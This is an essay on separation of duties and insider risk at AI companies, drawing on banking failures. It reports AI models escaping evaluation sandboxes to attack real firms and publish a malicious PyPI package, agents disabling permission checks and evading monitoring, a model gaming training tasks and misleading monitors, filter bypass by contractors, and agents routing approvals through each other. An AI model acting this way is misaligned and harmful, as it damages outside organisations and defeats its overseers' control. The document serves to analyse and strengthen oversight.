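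One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly used that person's credentials and details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, to work out where to find the model. They used it regularly but avoided hacking tasks, reportedly to escape detection. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could access other unreleased models. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's environment and had no sign that its own systems were affected.

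The August Risk Report probably described the same incident, though neither account explicitly connects them. According to the report, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The Next Web reported that the contractors could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. It found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

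The company could act very quickly once it knew about the misuse, but its own checks had not detected it. An approved contractor has a reason to use the model, so their logins would look normal in a log. To catch the misuse, a reviewer would have had to compare each contractor's use with their assigned work. For example, if the contract covers rating answers on weekdays and the contractor's key is used for general conversation on Sunday night, somebody outside the contractor's team should suspend the key and ask the contractor's employer for an explanation.

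### The tests with Irregular

Anthropic regularly tests whether its models can break into computers. Some of these tests run in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. A model receives an invented scenario and has to find secret information on another machine. The models run without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds for the public, so the environment has to contain the models.

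Anthropic began searching its own records in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

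In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company, extracted login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

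Anthropic started the review on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, and Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote in September that it had gone undetected for roughly three months. He asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them".

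In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it had found only in August. Its original search had missed some transcripts, which staff found while gathering material for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. The earliest known incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, a longer delay than previously known. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other case as serious.

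Anthropic and Irregular had divided the work, and neither had checked that the environment was sealed, so this could happen without anyone hiding anything. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly and that real-time monitoring would have exposed the problem sooner. That spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it added that this security drive had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

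Even a reviewer who read the log the next morning would have been too late to prevent some of the harm, because the malicious package was public for only an hour. For tests like these, the monitor has to be able to stop the run, and the tester should not be able to switch the monitor off.

The monitor also needs evidence beyond the model's own account. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, a system that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI incident because they accepted Claude Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Société Générale's staff had similarly accepted Kerviel's explanations. A network log showing connections to PyPI's real addresses would have contradicted the model's claim.

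Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, state which systems are off limits, and run a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise. These rules assign jobs that nobody had done properly before, but the testing company still monitors its own test. Because the model reaches the test environment only through Anthropic's interface, Anthropic could add a second check by comparing its own record of each session with the tester's, as a bank compares its books with a counterparty's.

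### Agents outside the monitoring

The August Risk Report also described an incident inside Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an open-ended task to an AI agent (a model that works in many steps using software tools) on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's AI use, and its automated monitoring did not cover it either.

Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. These agents also escaped monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because it noticed the jobs were missing.

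Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident and that the agent had meant to remove nothing except jobs it had started itself, but the company cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. But in a passage that thezvi quoted, Anthropic conceded that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of its most sensitive clusters. On 31 August, it said it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents and was building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

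Anthropic later reported that its monitoring had caught Claude Mythos 5.1 starting other agents without permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored cases. This figure is reassuring about monitored work, but it can't show how often the same thing happens in unmonitored work. Unmonitored employees may also be the ones doing the unusual or sensitive work that the company most needs a record of.

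An exemption from logging is itself a sensitive permission. Neither the employee who would be exempt nor a manager who wants the project finished quickly should be able to grant it. A company could require security staff to approve each exemption and set an end date. It could also configure the cluster to prevent agents from starting unless they are connected to the log, so that old instructions cannot create an exemption by accident.

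### Misuse, or a job that nobody did

Only one of the three cases clearly involved an insider who misused access.

| Case | Misuse by an authorised person | Job that nobody did adequately | How Anthropic found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors and Mythos Preview | Yes | Comparing contractors' use with their assigned work | An outside tip |
| Tests with Irregular | No sign of any | Checking the network was sealed and reading its logs | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
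| Unmonitored agents | No sign of any, but no monitoring record | Bringing every user and agent under monitoring | Missing computing jobs |

Splitting powers between more people can stop a dishonest contractor, but it may make it more likely that a job is left unassigned, because each person or company can assume that another has checked the network. An organisation therefore also needs to name one person who must confirm that each check took place. For the Irregular tests, that person could have been an Anthropic engineer who tried to reach the internet from inside the environment before every evaluation and recorded the result.

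The cases also show that a lack of known misuse doesn't prove that a company's controls work. An insider could have exploited any of these gaps. The employee whose activity wasn't logged appears to have been honest, but a dishonest one in the same position could have run agents on the sensitive cluster for weeks, provided they didn't break anything.

### Teams too small to divide the work

A team of five may be too small to have a separate user, approver, log keeper and log reader. Barings' auditors faced this problem in 1994. They criticised Leeson's dual role in the front and back offices but accepted that he would have to stay involved in both because the back office lacked experienced staff. They could have insisted that someone in London receive the exchange's statements directly and check them against the bank's own records.

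A small AI team can do something similar by having someone outside the team hold the logs. Many cloud storage services can lock a file so that nobody can change or delete it for a set period. The team can send its logs to such a service through an account that a director or an outside accountant controls. This costs little, and it prevents the team's only system administrator from editing the record of her own work.

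Team members can also take turns reading sessions, as long as nobody reads their own. If the team runs 200 sessions a week and the reader picks 20 at random, a single bad session has a 10% chance of being picked. If someone misuses the model in ten sessions, the chance that the reader picks at least one of them is about 65%. The team can improve on this by reading every session that used an unrestricted model and sampling the rest.

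The computing bill is a useful second source because the supplier writes it. If the logs account for 300 hours of processor time in a month and the bill shows 380, someone ran 80 hours of work that the logs missed, whether through misuse or a fault. The director can make this check in minutes without understanding the research. However, it would miss a few short conversations, which use too little computing to stand out.

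Banks also use compulsory leave. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures and supervises US banks, recommends that bank staff spend at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties each year. A colleague takes over the work, which is likely to expose any fraud that needs daily attention. Kerviel told investigators that he had taken only four days off in 2007 and that this should have alerted his managers. An AI team should also suspend the absent person's access, because otherwise they could keep up the deception remotely. Leave is much less useful against someone who needs to use the model only once.

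These compensating controls all work after misuse has happened. A team that cannot accept that delay can do without access to the unrestricted model. It can write the test questions, ask the model's developer to run them on that version, and receive only the results it needs.

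## Independent security staff and executives who can overrule them

A company can split the powers to request, approve and record an action among people who all depend on the same manager. Suppose a security engineer must approve every transfer of model weights. Her manager runs the next launch, sets her bonus and decides whether to promote her. Two days before the launch, a researcher asks to move the weights to a new cluster. The request looks slightly odd, and checking it would delay the launch by a day.

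Say the delay would cost the company $1 million and a theft would cost it $1 billion. If p is the chance that the request is a theft, the company should want a check whenever:

p > $1 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.1%

The engineer expects to lose $20,000 of her bonus if she delays the launch, and $500,000 in future earnings if she approves a theft. The check is worth it to her only when:

p > $20,000 ÷ $500,000 = 4%

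If the chance of theft is 2%, she is personally better off approving, even though the company's expected loss is $20 million. She may still refuse out of conscience, but her job title gives her no incentive to. If someone with no stake in the launch date set her pay, she would have no reason to avoid the check.

### The three lines model and its record in banks

Many large companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk into three "lines", which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes. Operating teams provide the company's products and are ultimately responsible for the risks they take. Risk, compliance and security staff advise those teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, who do neither job, examine whether the whole arrangement works and report to the board of directors rather than to senior management.

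In an AI company, the operating teams would include the researchers who train models and the engineers who release them. A security team would set the rules for access to model weights and watch for violations. An internal auditor might ask for the evidence behind a sample of 50 past approvals and tell the board how many approvers had read the request.

Most large banks had some version of this model before the 2008 financial crisis, and it did not stop them from taking ruinous risks. In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that banks had blurred responsibilities between the lines of defence and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in revenue.

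Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank that needed a rescue in 2008. He later told Parliament that he had warned the board about the bank's sales culture, and that the chief executive then dismissed him and replaced him with a sales manager. HBOS denied that he lost his job for raising concerns, and an accounting firm it hired rejected his claims. Whatever the reason, the chief executive could remove the person responsible for challenging the bank's strategy. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has since said that a bank's board should approve the dismissal of its chief risk officer.

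Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, traced such failures to several weaknesses in the model. Traders' pay rewarded risk. Risk staff often lacked independence, and many lacked the skills to understand what the traders were doing. Internal auditors relied on subjective judgements about where the risks lay. Schuett acknowledges the criticism but still considers the model the most carefully worked-out system available. The criticism mostly concerns banks that had the three lines on paper but gave the people in them no power, a mistake an AI company could easily repeat.

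### What makes a challenge effective

In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the mathematical models that banks use to price assets and measure risk. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning that informed people who had not built a model should look for its faults and be able to get them corrected.

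SR 11-7 named three conditions for effective review. Reviewers need an incentive to find faults, which usually means separating them from the developers and not paying them for quick approvals. They also need enough technical knowledge to find the faults and enough influence to make the developers act. The guidance treated separate reporting lines as helpful but said banks should judge independence by what reviewers did and what changed as a result.

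JPMorgan Chase showed how a separate reviewer can fail. In January 2012 its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare cash, introduced a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of its trades. A separate group had to approve the model, and the office pressed the reviewers to finish quickly. The bank's own investigation found some evidence that they rushed as a result and may have been more willing to overlook flaws. One spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. The office lost more than $6 billion that year.

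In April 2026 US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, but SR 11-7's three conditions are still a useful test for an AI company. In August 2026 Anthropic described a relevant failure. Its automated monitors had flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and the company required a person to rule on each flag. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It did not say whether the reviewers answered to the teams that needed the environments, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem was incentive, knowledge or influence.

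### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett argues that AI developers do not appear to follow established practice in managing risk and should therefore set up internal audit departments. These would be permanent departments with access to the board, distinct from the employees who test a model before release. If those employees test whether Claude or GPT can help make a weapon, internal auditors would check whether the company chose suitable tests, acted on the results and told the board about the bad ones.

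He expects three benefits. Auditors could identify ineffective practices. They could give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, which directors otherwise learn about mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers, so an employee who thinks the head of security is ignoring a flaw could tell someone who does not work for the head of security.

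Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on individual auditors recognising bad practices. The last limit may be the hardest for AI companies to overcome, because few people understand large training runs well enough to audit them, and most of those people work for the companies or want to work for them.

WorldCom, an American telephone company, shows both the value of internal audit and the danger of placing auditors under the executives they audit. In 2002 its internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had inflated its profits by recording billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had ordered the false entries, and he oversaw Cooper's department day to day. But Cooper could also report to the board's audit committee, which had the power to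 act against him. She did so when he asked her to postpone the audit, and the board dismissed him within weeks.

### Who can stop a release or a training run

Under the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, internal experts draft a report on a model's risks and separate reviewers criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors.

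The board and the Trust normally receive the report after the decision. They must approve the decision in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. This exception is sensible because executives under commercial pressure could use that argument to justify almost anything. But the same two people can still approve a model without the board if they conclude that its risks are acceptable in their own right.

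The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy, approving decisions under it and receiving reports of violations. The policy does not specify who sets the officer's pay or who can dismiss them. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A senior scientist has the knowledge and influence needed for effective challenge, but also has a strong interest in the success of the company's research.

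OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. The company's Safety Advisory Group advises on these decisions. OpenAI (2025) described the group as a cross-functional body that evaluates risks and ways to reduce them. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the chief executive appoints the group's members and makes the final decision or delegates it.

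The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse that decision. OpenAI gave its whole board a similar power in December 2023. According to *OpenAI Grants Board Veto Power*, the company planned to send the advisory group's reports to executives and directors simultaneously. Directors who receive only the executives' summary may never learn that the group objected. In 2024 OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendation to establish independent governance for safety and security. But the November 2026 document says only that OpenAI's determinations "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so it is unclear which decisions must reach them.

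The committee also needs its own staff to investigate for it. A few part-time directors can't examine a training system themselves, so without staff they must rely on the employees whose work they are judging. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, a prominent critic told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

Google DeepMind has published less about individual responsibility. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework says that corporate governance bodies review its plans for dangerous models. Its examples are DeepMind's councils on advanced AI and on responsibility and safety, and a compliance council at Google. DeepMind has said that its chief operating officer co-chairs the responsibility council, so an executive helps run one of the bodies that check the company's projects. DeepMind is part of Google, so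 Google's management can overrule it, but the framework does not give an independent board committee a veto.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of these rules | February 2026 policy | April 2025 policy and November 2026 statement | February 2025 framework |
| Who advises | Internal experts and separate reviewers | Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal councils |
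| Who outside management has a formal role | Board and Trust, which must approve in one case | Board committee, which can reverse decisions | None named |

Companies have to act faster when a training run starts to go wrong. Since August 2026, OpenAI has sent serious alerts about a model's behaviour to its safety, security and research teams. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), those teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule shifts the burden of proof to the researcher who wants to continue the run, when it would normally fall on the security engineer who wants to stop it.

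The rule will work only if a security engineer can apply it when a senior researcher disagrees. OpenAI has not said what happens if the two teams disagree. One executive, Amelia Glaese, is also responsible for both research and safety. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Glaese, the vice president of "research and safety", saying that staff could not proceed with their workloads until they met the new requirements. Combining the jobs gives safety a representative among research leaders, but any delay she imposes for safety also slows research she is responsible for.

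Anthropic and OpenAI have both stopped work when problems arose. Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after noticing that the model was gaming its tasks, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model reached the internet in September, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. The companies lost time and money through these decisions, but their executives supported them, so these cases don't show whether safety staff could have stopped the work against an executive's wishes.

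### What OpenAI's staff warned about

Current and former OpenAI employees have described losing such arguments. In September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

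Staff also told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions. The newspaper did not report which of them has the final say if they disagree.

In NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November, five people familiar with OpenAI said staff had been raising concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some employees thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense.

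According to the complaints, OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. Researchers kept much of their documentation on GitHub and Slack. Employees also modified the sandboxes where they tested models, and the company did not always check those changes for security problems.

OpenAI disputes much of this. It told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. It said that its most sensitive work is in separate, restricted repositories, that its shared repository does not contain model weights, and that it now regularly reviews its internal tools. Its spokesman told The New York Times that the company takes all security concerns seriously but recognises "a need to move faster".

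There is strong evidence that employees gave warnings, because The New York Times saw the messages, but weaker evidence that better monitoring would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the sources are anonymous, and people who leave a company unhappy are more likely to talk to reporters than people whose managers listened to them. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which its report disclosed.

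An earlier dispute also shows how hard these claims are to judge from outside. In 2023, OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo arguing that China could infiltrate the company, and shared it with some directors after a hacker had taken details of GPT-4. OpenAI later dismissed him. According to CryptoSlate, the company said that his concerns were not the reason, that it disagreed with his description of its security, and that it had told the board about the hack before he joined. An auditor with access to the board's papers could have checked whether directors had received a full account.

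Employees who lose an argument with a manager need someone else to take it to. OpenAI introduced an anonymous hotline in April 2024 and assigned reports of possible violations to its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams. This is awkward if the complaint is about security. Anthropic lets staff choose among recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board also receives quarterly updates on complaints, whether or not the company upholds them.

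Wide internal access is more dangerous now that AI tools can search documents much faster than people can. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He has not been convicted, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

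### Product engineers on loan to security

Both companies moved many product engineers into security in 2026. In August, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its product engineers, according to one of Reuters' sources. *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026), an article on the Czech site Centrum.cz about a plan OpenAI published in November, gives the same proportion. It reports that the engineers used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to investigate suspected flaws, reproduce them in isolation and prepare fixes.

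Besides the product engineers mentioned earlier, Anthropic moved some researchers from training to security and safeguards in the spring, and paused most new product features. The security team directed the work, which took priority over research where necessary. Each group had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. As part of this work, the company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it.

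These transfers quickly gave the security teams people who already knew the systems. An outside recruit might need months to learn how a product handles passwords, while the engineer who built it could fix a flaw the same afternoon. This approach is also supported by three lines theory, under which operating teams are responsible for their own risks.

Borrowed engineers can have a conflict of interest if they also judge whether the work is adequate. An engineer who expects to return to her product team in three months may hesitate to report that the team took a dangerous shortcut, or to insist on a fix that would delay its next release, because the team's manager will soon decide her promotion. She may also have written the code she is reviewing.

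Anthropic's security team led the work, although the company did not say who decided that a group had met its criteria. At OpenAI, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, took charge of securing internal systems, according to NDTV. He can get product teams to cooperate, but he also has to weigh security delays against his own release dates. A company could keep the benefits of both arrangements by having product engineers build the fixes and letting permanent security staff, who report to someone else, decide whether the fixes are good enough.

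### When the order comes from the top

Independent reporting lines help when middle managers put speed ahead of security. They help less against management override, because top executives can usually change the reporting lines. At WorldCom, accounting staff entered false figures because senior managers told them to. Several people took part, so the duties were formally separate, but they all reported to the same chief financial officer.

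An executive at an AI company might order an engineer to provide an unrestricted model and tell the security team to stop logging its use, citing a confidential project. The engineer and the security team would both have reason to assume that somebody had authorised the orders. A company can make such orders harder to carry out by removing executives' technical access to weights and logs, which they rarely need, and sending any request for an exception directly to a director.

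Directors can use that power only if the rest of the company accepts their decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of whom held shares whose value depended on the company's future. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Although the dispute was not about a specific attempt to bypass a security control, it showed that a board with full legal authority over a chief executive may be unable to use it, especially if it has not prepared evidence that will persuade staff.

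Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that more capable AI would make this problem much worse. In the past, a leader who wanted to take over a country needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom could refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do that work, the leader would no longer need those people.

The paper describes three ways this could happen. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. He could also have developers train a secret loyalty into models that other organisations, including the military, later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks that nobody else can match. The leaders might run an AI company, a government or both in partnership.

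Today, an executive who wants to plant a hidden loyalty in a model needs researchers to prepare the data, train the model and keep quiet about it. Each of them can refuse in practice, even if no policy gives them that right. An executive who could give the whole job to AI agents would face no such resistance.

Davidson and his coauthors propose that companies write rules forbidding their models to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and apply those rules to internal use as well as customer use. They also recommend that companies test models for secret loyalties, log how leaders use the strongest systems, and protect the training process from tampering, including by senior staff. Under their proposal, companies would also publish what their models can do and give several independent groups access to the strongest capabilities, so that no group has them alone.

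The argument depends on AI becoming able to replace most of the people whose cooperation a coup requires, and nobody has shown that it can. A company with very capable models would still face armies, courts and rival companies with their own models. The proposed remedies also have drawbacks. Wider access to a powerful model makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also gives more people an opportunity to steal or misuse it. Restrictions on executives would also help against a chief executive who wanted to spy on a journalist or sabotage a competitor, so the case for them does not depend entirely on the risk of a coup.

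Anthropic's February 2026 policy recommends that, once AI can greatly speed up research in important fields, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. For AI research itself, the threshold is compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Making that case would probably require an internal usage policy and controls on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO", as well as on its most privileged technical staff.

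This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. Its plans for the same level of capability include the central logging described earlier but omit the passage about the chief executive. The February policy also leaves the chief executive as one of two people who decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, even if part of it concerns misuse by the chief executive. The board should decide whether that part is adequate. The policy already requires the board to approve any changes to it, so the chief executive can't rewrite it alone.

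### Emergencies

Executives may object that such checks would slow them down in an emergency. If a model is attacking a hospital's computers at three in the morning, nobody should need two directors' approval to shut it down.

This objection is right about stopping a model, but most such emergency actions reduce somebody's power. Cutting off a stolen account, blocking a network or halting a training run seldom helps a person steal or misuse anything. A company can therefore let one engineer on duty take these steps alone and require two people to restart what was stopped. OpenAI's Control Room system can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. A dishonest employee could use such a system to disrupt research, but the company would notice immediately and could undo most of the damage.

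Some emergencies do require more access. Security staff might need an unrestricted model to find the flaw that an attacker is using, or an engineer might have to open the weights to check whether someone has altered them. Here a second approval could cause a real delay, which depends on how many people are available to give it. Suppose each approver on call has an 80% chance of responding within ten minutes, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n approvers responds is:

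P(at least one responds) = 1 − 0.2ⁿ

If each approver can be reached 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least one is 80% with one approver, 99.2% with three and 99.97% with five. An attack that disables the company's phones and messages would affect all the approvers at once, so they also need another way to communicate.

If nobody responds, the company may still let an executive act alone rather than leave her helpless. Her emergency access should then cover a single task, expire within hours, alert a director automatically and be recorded in a log she can't edit. She would have to justify her decision the next morning to someone whose pay she does not set. These limits would not stop an executive determined to do irreversible harm in those few hours, so she should never be able to act alone on something like copying the weights outside the company, which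 can be done in that time.

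## When AI agents hold the separated roles

Separation of duties assumes that different people write, approve and release a change. At the leading AI companies, AI agents now do much of this work. One engineer may have one agent write a change, a second review it and a third release it. The company's records then show three accounts, but only one person knew about the change.

### How much code AI writes and reviews

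Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's stock market filing, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic had put the figure at over 80% in May, and in the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers had to approve it.

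These are the companies' own figures. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic's filing does not define a "contribution" or say how much of Claude's code goes live without human changes. Figures for individuals and teams can also exceed the company average. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said AI wrote all of his code, while a company spokesperson gave a figure of 70% to 90% for Anthropic as a whole. When Anthropic's chief executive made an earlier claim of 90%, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this was true of a minority of teams and that the company average was nearer 50%.

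At Anthropic, Claude both does work and helps check it. The company says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude's role in code review has grown since May 2025, when it was helping with routine changes. By June 2026, an automated Claude reviewer was reading proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they could be merged into the company's code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

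In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, but the bugs were accidents, so the test gives little idea of how often the reviewer would catch deliberate sabotage.

Human reviewers working at their old pace cannot keep up with the volume of new code. According to the filing, the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If a colleague spent 30 minutes a day reviewing one engineer's code in 2024, reviewing it with the same care would now take 22.5 hours a day. The true burden is probably smaller, since much of the extra code may be simple, but no company can hire enough reviewers to handle an increase of this size.

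In one project in April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for a class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Reading each fix for 15 minutes would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. Agents at Anthropic already spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Approvers therefore keep agents idle while they review, which is a strong reason to approve quickly.

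### Why two copies are not two people

A company under this pressure may be tempted to let one copy of a model write a change and another approve it. The copies can have different instructions and accounts, but they have the same weights, so a trick that works on one will often work on the other.

Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of bad changes. If a second reviewer also misses 30%, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%:

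P(both miss) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

If the second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first, both miss the same 30% and the second review adds nothing. Real pairs fall between this case and fully independent mistakes. For example, if the second reviewer misses 70% of what the first missed, 21% gets past both.

Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, mostly on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would produce a match only a third of the time. Models from the same company were more alike in their mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies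 had built them.

Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check each other's outputs, much as employees might notice a dishonest colleague. This is better than using two copies of one model, but results from Kim and colleagues suggest that the benefit may shrink as models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found the same trend. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

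Models favour their own writing too. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models write and then grade summaries of news articles. GPT-4 picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models tended to rate their own summaries above others that human judges considered equally good. Models trained to recognise their own work better also favoured it more.

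None of these experiments tested code review, and all of them used models that companies have since replaced, so a company cannot use the results to estimate how many bad changes its own AI reviewer would miss. The results do show that a company should measure how much two reviewers' mistakes overlap before counting them as two independent checks.

Tampering makes the problem worse. If a saboteur plants a hidden behaviour in a model during training, every copy of that model has it. The same trigger could then cause one copy to write harmful code and another to approve it.

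### One employee directing several agents

An insider can use agents to hold several roles at once if the company only requires the roles to belong to different accounts, not different people. Suppose an engineer may edit a system prompt but not release it. She can also instruct a maintenance agent whose account may approve and release prompts. If she edits the prompt and tells the agent to publish it, she has done the whole task alone without her own account exceeding its permissions.

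*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites a security company's warning that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

The check for a two-person rule therefore has to include agents. Let P(u) be the permissions of employee u, and let a₁ to aₘ be all the agents she can instruct, including any that her agents can start or instruct in turn. Her real permissions are:

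P*(u) = P(u) ∪ P(a₁) ∪ … ∪ P(aₘ)

The rule fails if P*(u) contains every permission the task needs. For the engineer above, P(u) contains only "edit", but P*(u) contains "edit", "approve" and "release". A company that reviews only its list of job roles will miss the problem. The list can also go out of date within minutes, because agents can start other agents.

An agent that uses an employee's login poses a simpler version of the same danger. The system cannot tell the employee's actions from the agent's, and the agent has all of the employee's access even if its task needs very little.

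Approvers can undo the separation of duties without being dishonest. For example, an engineer's agent might write a change, and her colleague, who has 60 requests waiting, might tell his own agent to handle them. Both people would appear in the log, but neither would have read the change. If both agents run on the same model, a single fallible model is checking its own work.

Companies can address much of this problem by treating whoever asks an agent for a change as the change's author, who cannot also review it. GitHub applies this rule to its Copilot coding agent in projects that require an approval, where the person who asked for the change cannot give that approval. Without such a rule, an engineer could have an agent write code and then approve it herself as the agent's work.

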